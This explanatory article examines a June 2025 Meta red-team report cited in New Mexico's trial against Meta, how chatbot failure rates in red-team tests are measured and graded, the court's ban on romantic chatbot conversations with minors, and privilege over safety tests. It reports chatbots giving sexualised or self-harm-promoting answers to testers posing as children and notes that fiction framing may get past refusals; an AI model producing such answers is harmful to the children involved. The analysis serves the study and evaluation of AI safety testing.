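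The first version overstated the results. The three rates were for one product, but "its chatbots" sounds like everything Meta offers. A reader could also take the opening sentence to mean that nearly 70% of at-risk children had come to harm, when the testers had counted answers that broke a policy. The story then mentioned the public release of AI Studio in July 2024 without saying whether AI Studio was the product tested, and many readers must have assumed it was.

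The second headline is better on the first point because it refers to a single product. But it presents Meta's account of the launch as fact, even though a witness had just testified that the product was deployed. Axios could have avoided this by attributing the claim to Meta.

Many copies of the first version stayed online, because reposts don't change when the original does. A forum user posted the Axios text on February 16 without Meta's answer. The news summary site Briefly and McCoy's university, NYU, both kept the old headline, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. NYU's page says the chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time", which is more careful than "nearly 70%", but it does not mention that Meta denies having launched the product. Someone who finds the figures through one of these pages would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

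### What the public can see

Reporters could watch the testimony remotely because Judge Biedscheid had refused Meta's request to prohibit video coverage. Siegel's *Bellwether Meta Social Media Safety Trial Begins in New Mexico* reports that the judge cited the strong presumption of access in the state's rules on courtroom cameras and his own good experience with cameras in long civil trials. Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) lists a recording of a February 16 session. If Meta's lawyers asked McCoy what he meant by "deployed", the exchange should be on that recording.

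The recordings have gaps. Courtroom View Network covered only what happened in front of the jury, so any argument between the lawyers about whether to admit the report took place off camera. New Mexico News, which also streamed the trial, warned viewers that a black screen might mean the court had barred it from broadcasting a witness or piece of evidence.

There is also a written transcript. Based on the page citations in Biedscheid's August 2026 decision, the February 16 session is somewhere between page 2,877, from the previous Friday, and page 3,550, from the following Tuesday. There is no known free public copy of those pages.

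The decision does not resolve the dispute, because the New Mexico First Judicial District Court did not cite the June 2025 report in its findings of fact. The findings cite what McCoy said on February 12 and 13 but nothing from February 16. Their only paragraph on chatbots relies instead on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation who testified in May, during the second phase of the trial.

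Outsiders know only the report's date, the names of its three categories, the three percentages and the few words McCoy used to describe it. They do not know the product's name, which language model it ran on, how many prompts the testers tried or whether the testers posed as children. They also do not know what the report recommended or who at Meta read it. Meta could clear up much of the uncertainty about the launch by naming the product.

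It is also unclear which version of the content policy the testers applied. In June 2025, two months before Reuters revealed Meta's Content Risk Standards, the standards still allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. If the testers used them, a chatbot could have flirted with a supposed child and passed the test.

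## What does a 66.8% failure rate in a red-team test measure?

The 66.8% failure rate for child sexual exploitation measures how often the chatbot failed when testers were trying to make it misbehave. Using it to estimate how many conversations with real users went wrong would require knowing how often those users write anything like the test prompts, and how the chatbot answers them when they do.

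### How testers arrive at the number

Researchers often call this kind of figure an attack success rate. In an invented example, 334 violations among 500 answers would give a rate of 66.8%. The rate depends on which harmful requests testers send, how they put them to the system, who or what grades the answers, and how they combine the grades into one figure (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

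The choice of prompts can raise or lower the failure rate even when the chatbot stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had given several models 160 supposedly harmful prompts. In some categories, including adult content, models "failed" on 80% to 94% of the prompts. But one of the adult-content prompts asked how adult websites' subscription model works, which a chatbot can explain without breaking any sensible policy.

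Developers also raise the failure rate on purpose by collecting prompts that their models have already failed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from tests built around cases that its existing models were still answering badly. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests.) On the new mental health test, the GPT-5 version used in ChatGPT since August 2025 failed 72.7% of the time, which is worse than any of Meta's three rates. Failure rates are much lower on easier prompts. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported no failures on hate in its standard test, but a 7.4% failure rate on non-violent hate in a harder one.

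### Repeated tries and longer chats

Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer another. Suppose each prompt has a 1 in 50 chance of getting a forbidden answer. If testers send every prompt once, the failure rate will be about 2%. If they send every prompt 50 times and count a prompt as failed when any of its answers is forbidden, the rate will be about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

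Something similar happened with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. The earlier study reported a 31% rate when the model answered each of the 160 prompts once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times, at a higher randomness setting, and got 83%. Their grader was not identical to the first one, but most of the rise presumably came from the extra tries. If Meta counted single attempts, as the phrase "failure rate" suggests, its figures do not have this problem.

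In longer conversations, the failure rate also depends on whether the test counts replies or whole conversations. If a chatbot gives ten replies and one breaks the policy, the failure rate is 10% per reply but 100% per conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a 12.2% failure rate for self-harm in its ordinary test, which grades only the final reply. In long simulated conversations, where OpenAI counts every reply, the rate is 8.7%. The lower rate doesn't show that long conversations are safer, because the share of conversations with at least one bad reply could be much higher than 8.7%.

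Models can also do better on single requests than in longer conversations, or the reverse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) found that the quality of answers to simulated children aged 7 to 11 fell by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale as conversations went on.

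### The grader's mistakes

A grader can miss a real violation or flag an acceptable answer. If *t* is the share of real violations that the grader catches, *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, and *r* the true failure rate, then on average

measured rate = *t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. In their example, both systems actually fail half the time, and the grader grades about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

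The formula can also be used to estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an AI grader that makes one kind of mistake 10% of the time and the other 30%. If Meta's grader had missed 10% of violations and wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable answers, the true rate for child sexual exploitation would be about 61% instead of 66.8%, and the rate for suicide and self-harm would be about 41% instead of 54.8%. If the grader had been more lenient, catching 80% of violations and wrongly flagging only 5% of acceptable answers, the true rate for child sexual exploitation would be about 82%.

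Testers can estimate these error rates by having people grade a sample of the same answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that testers publish the size of that sample and say whether they corrected the final figures. Human grading is imperfect too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged answers about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A pass-or-fail grade also gives a flirtatious remark the same weight as an explicit sexual scene.

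### Whether other safeguards were on

A chatbot is usually a language model with added protections, such as filters, hidden instructions and stricter settings for teenagers. Testers can try to break the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without the added protections, and it failed 19.4% of the hard prompts on sexual content. OpenAI said the finished product has an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. For GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship model, OpenAI ran the main tests without the added protections but ran the tests for users under 18 with the teenage protections on, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

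The outer layers can make a chatbot noticeably safer. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 could handle some areas of child safety better, and reported that it had largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions the model receives on the company's website. If Meta's testers used a model without these layers, the 66.8% figure probably overstates how often the chatbot would have failed on the same prompts in Instagram. But protections for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, pointed out in August 2026 that outsiders cannot tell how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age.

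### From failures in a test to failures in use

A chatbot's failure rate in a red-team test can be far higher than its failure rate in everyday use. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people have 100 million conversations a month with a chatbot, and 1 in 10,000 of them resembles a prompt from the test. That makes 10,000 conversations. If the chatbot fails in two-thirds of them, as it did in the test, about 6,700 conversations a month go wrong, or 67 in every million.

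Meta's lawyers could then use the test result to say truthfully that more than 99.99% of conversations were fine. New Mexico's lawyers could use the same result to say, also truthfully, that the chatbot failed thousands of people every month, and about 80,000 times a year.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If 1 conversation in 1,000 resembled a test prompt, the monthly total would be about 67,000. If the chatbot failed in only a tenth of the real conversations that resembled test prompts, because ordinary users are less cunning than testers, the original 6,700 would shrink to 1,000. The parent of a suicidal teenager needs to know how often the chatbot fails when someone talks to it about suicide, and a red-team test is more informative about that than the average over all conversations, 67 in a million.

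OpenAI has published real figures of both kinds. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 1 in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These are rare events in a very large population, as in the invented example.

But it would be wrong to multiply the 1 in 10,000 by the 72.7% failure rate on the mental health test, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go badly. Failure rates on a test and in real use can also fall by different amounts. After OpenAI updated the model, failures on the test fell by about 90%, while OpenAI estimated that failures in challenging mental health conversations with real users fell by 65%.

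### What a juror would need to know

The percentages that McCoy read out leave several questions open, and the answers could change what the June 2025 report means:

- How many answers did the graders check? If 66.8% is a simple share rounded to one decimal place, it must come from at least 184 answers, because no smaller number gives that percentage. The 54.8% for suicide and self-harm could come from as few as 31. With 184 answers the usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and with 31 it is about 18.
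- Who wrote the prompts, and what were they like? Meta has run tests with prompts in a child's voice. The Decoder, summarising a WIRED investigation, reports that contractors for Meta posed as minors and sent rival chatbots more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025. One spreadsheet from that project held over 3,700 prompts, according to ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex*, with hundreds on eating disorders and just over 200 on romance and sex. A single failure rate for the whole spreadsheet would say little about the romantic prompts.
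- Which version of the model did they test?
- Did the chatbot have any reason to think it was talking to a child? Arif and colleagues found that hints of a child speaker raised models' safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and that stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. A test that gave no age could therefore make a chatbot look worse than it would be with a known teenager.
- Who or what graded the answers, and how often did a second grader agree?
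- Did Meta fix the faults and run the test again? On OpenAI's mental health test, the failure rate fell from 72.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 7.4% for the version of October 3. A result can go out of date within weeks.

Most of this information would fit on one page, and Meta's lawyers had as much reason as the state's to show it to the jury if it helped their case.

### Other published tests

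Other developers and researchers have published results on similar subjects. Anthropic reported how three of its Claude 4.5 models answered single requests that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI compared its older voice model with a new one, GPT-Live-1, using artificial prompts written to provoke failures. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tested leading models, including Meta's LLaMA, with prompts suited to children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17. A later paper, *SproutBench* (2025), puts the failure rates on that test at 30% to 40%.

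Some of these sources publish the share of acceptable answers, which the table converts into a failure rate.

| Test | Subject | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, June 2025 | Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Meta, June 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 version | Sexual content involving minors | 9.4% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant | Sexual content involving minors | 19.0% |
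| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 models | Suicide and self-harm, clear risk | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| OpenAI, older voice model | Self-harm | 28% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 | Self-harm | 2% |
| Jiao and colleagues, several models | Child and teenage safety | 30% to 40% |

Meta's rates are the highest in the table, and the gap is widest on sexual content involving children. Meta's chatbot may have been worse, but Meta may also have used harder prompts or a stricter policy. The categories do not match well either. OpenAI's category presumably covers sexual content about minors whoever asks for it, whereas Meta's may also include a chatbot flirting with a child. Anthropic's very low rates are for obviously dangerous requests, and a tester who disguised a request as fiction would probably succeed more often. OpenAI warns that its own scores are generally not comparable from one system card to the next, because its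 policies, graders and prompts change, and they are even harder to compare with Meta's.

Some tests produce scores instead of a failure rate. Arif and colleagues, for example, score answers from 1 to 5. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tests 13 models that anyone can download and finds that even the best of them score negatively in some cases. It also cautions that a good score on its invented scenarios does not make a model suitable for teenagers to use unsupervised.

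### Does red-teaming reflect how people use the product?

Meta has argued that red-teaming does not reflect how users experience a product. This is sound as a point about frequency. Outside court, OpenAI gives much the same warning about its own results, including those for GPT-6 Astra's under-18 tests, which it says "should not be interpreted as estimates" of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use.

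The argument is a weaker reply to the charge that the chatbot had a fault. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are sceptical of comparisons between failure rates, accept that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof", because one bad answer is enough to show that a system can give it. Meta's testers got far more than one. The true rate of child sexual exploitation failures could be zero only if every answer was acceptable and the graders flagged two-thirds of them by mistake. That could happen if the prompts were as harmless as the question about subscriptions, but it is unlikely in a company's test of its own product against its own policy.

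Whether the fault existed in anything children could use is a separate question that depends partly on the dispute about the launch. Outside testing suggests that Meta's public chatbots had similar problems that summer. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in August that Meta AI, then open to users as young as 13, readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Its full risk assessment concluded that the chatbot regularly failed teenagers in crisis. These testers were also trying to elicit harmful responses, and Meta AI may not be the product in the June 2025 report. Their work therefore supports the claim that a live product had a fault, but gives no better idea of how often users encountered it.

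How well the failure rate reflects what teenagers would encounter depends on how hard the testers had to try. If they needed tricks that only a specialist would think of, few teenagers would get the same answers. If they wrote that they were 13 and wanted a girlfriend, the test was close to ordinary use, and Meta's argument is much weaker, even about frequency. Biedscheid later found that misuse by teenagers is foreseeable, which makes it harder to dismiss a prompt just because it breaks the rules. The prompts would show which kind of test it was, and Meta could estimate from its own traffic how often users write similar ones, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

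## What part did the chatbot evidence play in the verdict and the court's order?

The jury's verdict does not show how much weight jurors gave Meta's chatbot tests. Evidence about chatbots had a visible effect only in August 2026, when Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and minors in New Mexico. But he relied on a different expert and did not mention the June 2025 report.

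### The verdict and its arithmetic

The jury found Meta liable on March 24, 2026, the day after closing arguments. Jurors deliberated for one day, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. They found 75,000 violations of the UPA and set the penalty for each at $5,000, the highest the law allows, for a total of $375 million.

The state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*. That would have required 400,000 violations at $5,000 each. Fortune (2026) called the $375 million penalty a tiny fraction of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It equals about 16 hours of that revenue.

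Under instruction 16, each violation represented one young person who had used the platform because Meta had not properly explained its risks, not one false statement or bad chatbot answer. If Meta misled the same 15-year-old ten times, that counted as one violation at most, and as none if the teenager would have joined anyway.

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science and decision-making, told jurors that an average of 180,116 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. The jury's figure of 75,000 is about 42% of that average, but the comparison is rough because many more people passed through that age group over the seven years.

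Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse, had estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023, which is closer to the jury's count. Biedscheid did not connect the two figures, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

### How much the tests mattered to jurors

The jury gave a number of people and a sum of money, but no reasons. Instruction 16 referred to "the platform" as a whole, so jurors did not have to divide the 75,000 among chatbots, messages from strangers and Instagram's recommendations. They could have reached the same total without believing anything McCoy told them about chatbots.

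The dates suggest that chatbots explain at most a small part of the total. Meta opened the chatbot tool to the public in 2024, and the report is from June 2025, so hiding the tool's risks could not have led someone to join Instagram in 2019. If jurors counted young people across the years in Ward's figures, most of those they counted had probably started using the platform before the tool's public release.

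The test results could have had more influence on the size of the penalty. Jurors could have chosen less than $5,000 per violation, and learning that Meta's chatbot had failed two-thirds of its tests on child sexual exploitation may have made them less lenient. But they had also heard from Eric Crites, the head of a Santa Fe school, whose 15-year-old son was a victim of sextortion on Instagram. (Sextortion means threatening to expose someone's nude images, usually for money.) Testimony like his could explain the maximum penalty even without the test results.

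McCoy's chatbot testimony was also a small part of what jurors heard. The February 16 session takes up fewer than 700 pages of a transcript that had passed page 11,300 by March 12, or about 6% at most. But jurors may remember a striking percentage after they have forgotten days of other evidence.

A juror's own explanation of the decision would be better evidence than any of these inferences. The closing arguments would show whether the state's lawyers thought the test results were worth repeating, but not whether the jury agreed.

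### The judge's chatbot expert

Biedscheid's decision is more informative because he had to give reasons for it. The term "red-teaming" does not appear in its 68 pages. The court cited McCoy only on addictive design, including his testimony that Meta knew its products used "Attention-Capture Damaging Patterns" and knew the harm they caused.

The judge's finding on chatbots relies on expert testimony that Brian Levine gave six weeks after the jury's verdict, and it cites about eight pages of that testimony. Levine described how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and the dangers for users under 18. The finding gives no failure rate and does not identify any New Mexico child harmed by a chatbot.

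Biedscheid may still have considered the June 2025 report. He wrote that he had considered all the relevant evidence from both phases, and a judge need not cite everything he considers. Levine may have been the more convenient source because he testified in the phase that Biedscheid was deciding himself. By relying on Levine, the judge also avoided deciding whether Meta had ever launched the product in the report.

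The test results could still have affected Biedscheid's decision indirectly. To find a public nuisance, he had to conclude that Meta had acted unreasonably, and he treated the jury's finding of 75,000 violations as evidence that it had. If the chatbot figures helped persuade the jury, they contributed to this conclusion. But he added that the state had proved unreasonableness in other ways, each sufficient on its own, so he would have reached the same result without the verdict.

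Chatbots were a minor part of the nuisance case. Only four of the decision's 201 numbered paragraphs deal with them. The findings on mental health rest on research into social media, and Biedscheid thought the most significant harm from sextortion and grooming came from Meta's algorithms recommending adults and adolescents to each other.

### Misuse that Meta should have expected

Biedscheid criticised Meta most sharply for an inconsistency in its defence. Meta had spent a lot of time in both phases showing that teenagers often get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet with chatbots, he wrote, Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as instructed. He concluded that malicious or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable" but something Meta should reasonably have expected.

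On Biedscheid's reasoning, a company has to plan for users who misuse its chatbot. A red-team tester imitates those users, so the test shows how the product responds to misuse that the company should expect. This weakens one version of the argument that red-team prompts are artificial. Meta could argue that a tester who breaks the rules to get a forbidden answer shows only what happens when someone misuses the product, and that the user is to blame.

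The reasoning does not affect Meta's argument about frequency. Foreseeable misuse can still be rare, and Biedscheid made no finding about how often teenagers have sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots. The reasoning also would not cover prompts so elaborate that only a specialist would think of them.

Biedscheid's reasoning also has legal limits. He was writing about chatbots in use and did not address the value of red-team tests. He was deciding how to prevent future harm, not whether Meta had deceived anyone. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's reasoning.

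Meta may have a good argument on appeal that little evidence supports the chatbot finding. Under New Mexico law as Biedscheid described it, a court can order a company to abate harm that is already happening or highly probable, but not harm that is merely possible. Levine's testimony, as the judge summarised it, was about what people can do with the chatbots. The measurement in the June 2025 report might have helped to show more than possible harm, but only if the state could connect the tested product with one that the public could use.

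### What the order forbids

Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" two kinds of conversation in New Mexico. The first is a romantic or sexualised interaction between one of Meta's chatbots and a user under 18. The second is an adult using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18. The second prohibition would cover romantic characters under 18 created by adults, which Meta's head of child safety policy had objected to in January 2024.

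The order says Meta need only use "reasonable best efforts" to develop software that recognises children under 13, but it makes no such allowance for chatbots. One flirtatious answer to a 17-year-old in Albuquerque would therefore arguably be a violation. Because chatbots answer with some randomness, Meta could probably guarantee full compliance only by blocking far more than the order requires.

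The rule for adults could also cover legitimate conversations. A mother who asks Meta AI how to talk to her 15-year-old about a first boyfriend is discussing a romantic interaction with a minor. So is a man who describes the abuse he suffered as a child and asks where to find help. A court would presumably read the rule more narrowly, but Biedscheid wrote no exceptions, so Meta's engineers will have to decide which conversations it covers.

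It is unclear whether the ban covers chatbots inside WhatsApp. The chatbot paragraphs refer to Meta's chatbots in general. But Biedscheid found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance, because it does not recommend people or content to teenagers, and he wrote that his abatement orders do not apply to it. That reason has little to do with chatbots, which can send flirtatious messages to teenagers on WhatsApp as easily as on Instagram.

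The judge treated chatbots more strictly than the features at the centre of the case. He refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scrolling or recommendation algorithms, partly because Section 230 and the First Amendment might protect the way Meta presents other people's posts, and partly because rivals use the same features. He did not raise competition in relation to chatbots, although other companies offer them too. He also did not explain how Section 230 or the First Amendment applies to a chatbot's answers. He may have thought it obvious that Meta's own software produces them, but Meta could raise both points on appeal.

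Meta had already suspended teenagers' access to AI characters, so for now the ban in the court's order mainly concerns the general assistant. It would also limit what Meta could offer teenagers if it brought the characters back.

Meta would have to work out which users are under 18 and which are in New Mexico. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that checking a user's internet address would work "reasonably well enough" for location. Age is harder to determine. If Meta believes a user is a minor but cannot estimate a precise age, the order requires it to treat the user as under 18 until the user proves otherwise.

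### No duty to test chatbots

Biedscheid did not order Meta to red-team its chatbots or publish any test results. The order explicitly requires Meta to test only changes to its CyberTip reporting system, to make sure they work as intended. CyberTips are the reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that Meta sends to a national clearinghouse.

The judge did order measurements elsewhere. Meta must report how much new child sexual abuse material it detects, and must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the order. A similar rule for chatbots might have required Meta to run a fixed set of prompts every six months and report the failure rate. Without one, the state will find it hard to tell whether Meta's prohibitions actually prevent the forbidden conversations.

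The state had asked for an independent child safety monitor, but Biedscheid refused because the request was vague about what the monitor would measure and what would count as compliance. Returning to the comparison with a polluting factory, he wrote that a monitor would normally measure known pollutants and report whether their levels were satisfactory. For chatbots, a red-team test with agreed prompts and an agreed policy would come close to that kind of measurement. He left open the possibility of appointing a monitor later for a specific requirement that keeps causing disputes.

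For now, Meta must report on its own compliance with every part of the order by June 30 and December 31 each year, and file the reports with the court. The reports must therefore address chatbots, but Meta can choose what evidence to include. New Mexico can ask outside experts to assess compliance, and they could test the public chatbots themselves. If they found violations, the state could ask the court for further orders or penalties.

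### The rest of the relief

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm to young people in New Mexico. Most of it, $420 million, is for treatment, and $90 million is for screening and assessment. The rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. None of it is specifically for harm from chatbots. The fund is meant to repair harm, unlike the jury's $375 million penalty, though news reports sometimes call the $567 million a fine.

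The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years because he thought a longer programme would pay for harms that do not yet exist. He reduced the amount further because other social media companies share the blame. Meta's own obligations also last five years. They include limiting users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, hiding "like" counts on their accounts by default, and blocking messages to them from adults they are not connected to.

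The settlement of up to $18 billion that Meta reached with other states later in August does not include an equivalent chatbot ban. Good Morning America reported that New Mexico and Florida were the only states outside the settlement. Torrez told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections New Mexico already won*, that he had hoped a national deal would include "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". He was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots. Such a law could cover companies that Biedscheid had no power over because they were not part of this lawsuit.

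### The appeal and a separate $25 billion judgment

Meta said in March that it would appeal the verdict, and in August that it would appeal Biedscheid's decision. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Meta has filed an appeal or a court has put any part of the order on hold. Under the order, an appeal stops the five-year period from running if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee that it will pay if it loses. Otherwise, Meta's first compliance report is due on December 31, 2026.

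New Mexico won its $25 billion judgment against Meta in October 2026 in a separate privacy case, which it filed in 2021. That case also involved the UPA, but the jury counted violations differently. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that jurors multiplied the number of misleading statements by their potential audience and arrived at more than 43 million violations. Legal experts expect Meta to argue that the judge should have counted only people who actually saw the statements. Instruction 16 is less vulnerable to that objection because it limited the count to young people whose decision to use the platform depended on what Meta had failed to tell them. Meta could still object that the jury had to estimate how many such people there were.

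## Can a company keep its safety tests out of court by claiming privilege?

A company usually cannot use privilege to keep a safety test out of court if it ran the test to build or improve a product. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither normally covers an engineer's test report. Some companies have lawyers commission their red-teaming, which strengthens the privilege claim but makes the results harder for engineers to use.

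No known public record shows Meta claiming privilege over the June 2025 report. In other lawsuits, Meta did claim privilege over four documents in which its researchers discussed lawyers' advice about studies of teenagers. Courts in Washington and California reached opposite conclusions about those documents.

### What the two protections cover

New Mexico's lawyer-client privilege, in rule 11-503 of its rules of evidence, covers confidential communications made so that a lawyer can provide legal services to a client. The usual justification is that people who fear disclosure will not tell their lawyers the truth, which lawyers need in order to advise them on how to obey the law. The leading decision on companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, from 1981. Upjohn, a drug maker, had its lawyers send managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials,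 and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court held that privilege could cover what ordinary employees, not just top executives, told the company's lawyers.

Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than privilege in that, under the federal rule, an opponent can obtain factual material by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strictly.

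Suppose engineers test a chatbot in May to decide whether to release it in July, and write a report on how often it encouraged self-harm. Attorney-client privilege does not cover the report because they did not write it to get legal advice. Work-product protection does not cover it either, because they would have written it even if nobody had threatened to sue. Sending an ordinary business document like this to a company lawyer does not make it privileged. If an engineer attaches the report to an email asking the lawyer whether the company must warn users, privilege would probably cover the email but not the report.

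Labeling a document as legal also does little to keep it out of court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case about AI training, a Meta employee who was not a lawyer had changed the status of an internal entry to "LEGAL_REVIEW". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that privilege did not cover the text that followed, because the employee was carrying out a business compliance policy and the text neither contained nor requested legal advice.

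Courts have settled many of the details in disputes over reports that companies commission after data breaches. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 case in which a law firm, Clark Hill, failed to keep such a report privileged. The judge found that the firm's "true objective" had been to get a security company's expertise, not legal advice. In another case, the health insurer Premera had changed its contract with a security company so that the company reported to outside lawyers. According to JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info*, the court ruled that this change did not make everything produced afterward privileged, because the work itself had stayed the same, but it did protect draft reports sent to the lawyers for review. A chatbot developer that merely redirected its regular test reports to the legal department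 would face the same objection that its work had not changed.

### Tests with more than one purpose

Many safety tests have both a legal and a business purpose. For example, a developer may want to know whether its chatbot breaks a child safety law and whether parents will trust it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that whether a communication with both purposes is privileged depends on its primary purpose.

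The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applies a broader test for privilege. *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014) concerned a defence contractor's internal investigation into whether it had inflated costs and taken kickbacks in Iraq. The trial judge ordered the contractor to hand over the documents because regulations and company policy had required the investigation anyway. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision. It held that obtaining legal advice need only be *a* primary purpose of the investigation, meaning one of its significant purposes. A red-team test run partly for a company's lawyers and partly for its engineers could therefore be privileged in one federal court and not in another.

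The Ninth Circuit (2025) also held that privilege covered something close to a safety review, the meetings of a San Diego County Sheriff's Department board that reviews critical incidents. The department's chief legal adviser took part, and everyone at the meetings worked for the department. Judge Koh dissented, partly because she thought the majority should have deferred to the trial judge's finding about the board's primary purpose. The decision could help a company whose lawyers lead its safety reviews, but the split suggests that the outcome can depend on whether appellate judges defer to the trial judge's finding about a review's purpose.

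### Advice about a test and facts from a test

Privilege protects communications, but not the facts they contain. In *Upjohn*, the tax authorities could not obtain the questionnaires, but they could still question the employees who had answered them about the payments. If a Meta lawyer had written a memo on whether a 66.8% failure rate broke the Unfair Practices Act, privilege would have covered the memo, but New Mexico could still have asked a Meta engineer under oath how often the chatbot failed.

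Before trial, opponents can use written questions and testimony to obtain even facts that employees learned only from a privileged report, according to Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke of the law firm Luminos.Law in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*.

Even so, withholding the report would help a company. An engineer who testifies a year later may honestly remember only that "self-harm was a weak area". A dated document with three percentages is much more persuasive, and the other side can use it to decide what to ask.

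### Having lawyers commission the red-teaming

When Eichen and colleagues wrote in August 2024, no court had directly decided whether red-teaming of an AI system can be privileged. They thought it probably could be, if lawyers directed it to advise on legal compliance and the company handled the results carefully. They recommended copying Target, the retailer, which ran two separate investigations after a data breach, one for business purposes and one directed by outside lawyers. A court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged.

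A developer following this model would have its own engineers test the chatbot as usual, and outside lawyers would hire a different company for the legal tests. The contract would state that the work was for legal advice, and the report would connect its findings to particular laws. The subject of the tests also matters, because a lawyer has a more obvious role in testing whether a hiring tool discriminates than in testing general performance. Meta's testers measured the June 2025 results against the company's own content policy rather than a statute, which would have made privilege harder to claim.

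Companies can have reasons other than secrecy to involve lawyers in safety testing. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) reports that the firm tested a virtual shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and other tools for large companies. It argues that engineers often cannot foresee legal problems, because a chatbot can work exactly as designed and still give unlawful advice. The firm sells such testing, but its point is fair. An engineer might approve a helpful answer about medication that a lawyer would recognize as a regulatory violation.

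DLA Piper also recommends testing early and again at key stages, and working closely with the development team. This is sensible engineering but makes privilege harder to claim. Eichen and colleagues advise keeping the legal and business tests apart, because a judge may treat tests that guide everyday development as ordinary product testing. But a company can act on its lawyers' findings without necessarily losing privilege. A federal appeals court held in *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* that documents stayed privileged even though the company had based business decisions on the legal advice.

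### What engineers lose

The main drawback of lawyer-directed testing is that fewer people can use the results. Eichen and colleagues advise sharing the findings only with employees who need them to address the legal risks, and keeping that group as small as possible. But an engineer who has to repair a chatbot needs the prompts, the answers and the grades, not just a message from the legal department that the chatbot "needs improvement on self-harm."

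Lawyers have run technical work in cybersecurity for years, so the field gives a fair idea of what happens when they do. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers often told security companies not to recommend improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client and preferred companies that did not know the client's systems well. Law firms were increasingly asking for no final report. One investigator recalled a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and did not understand the technical standards involved.

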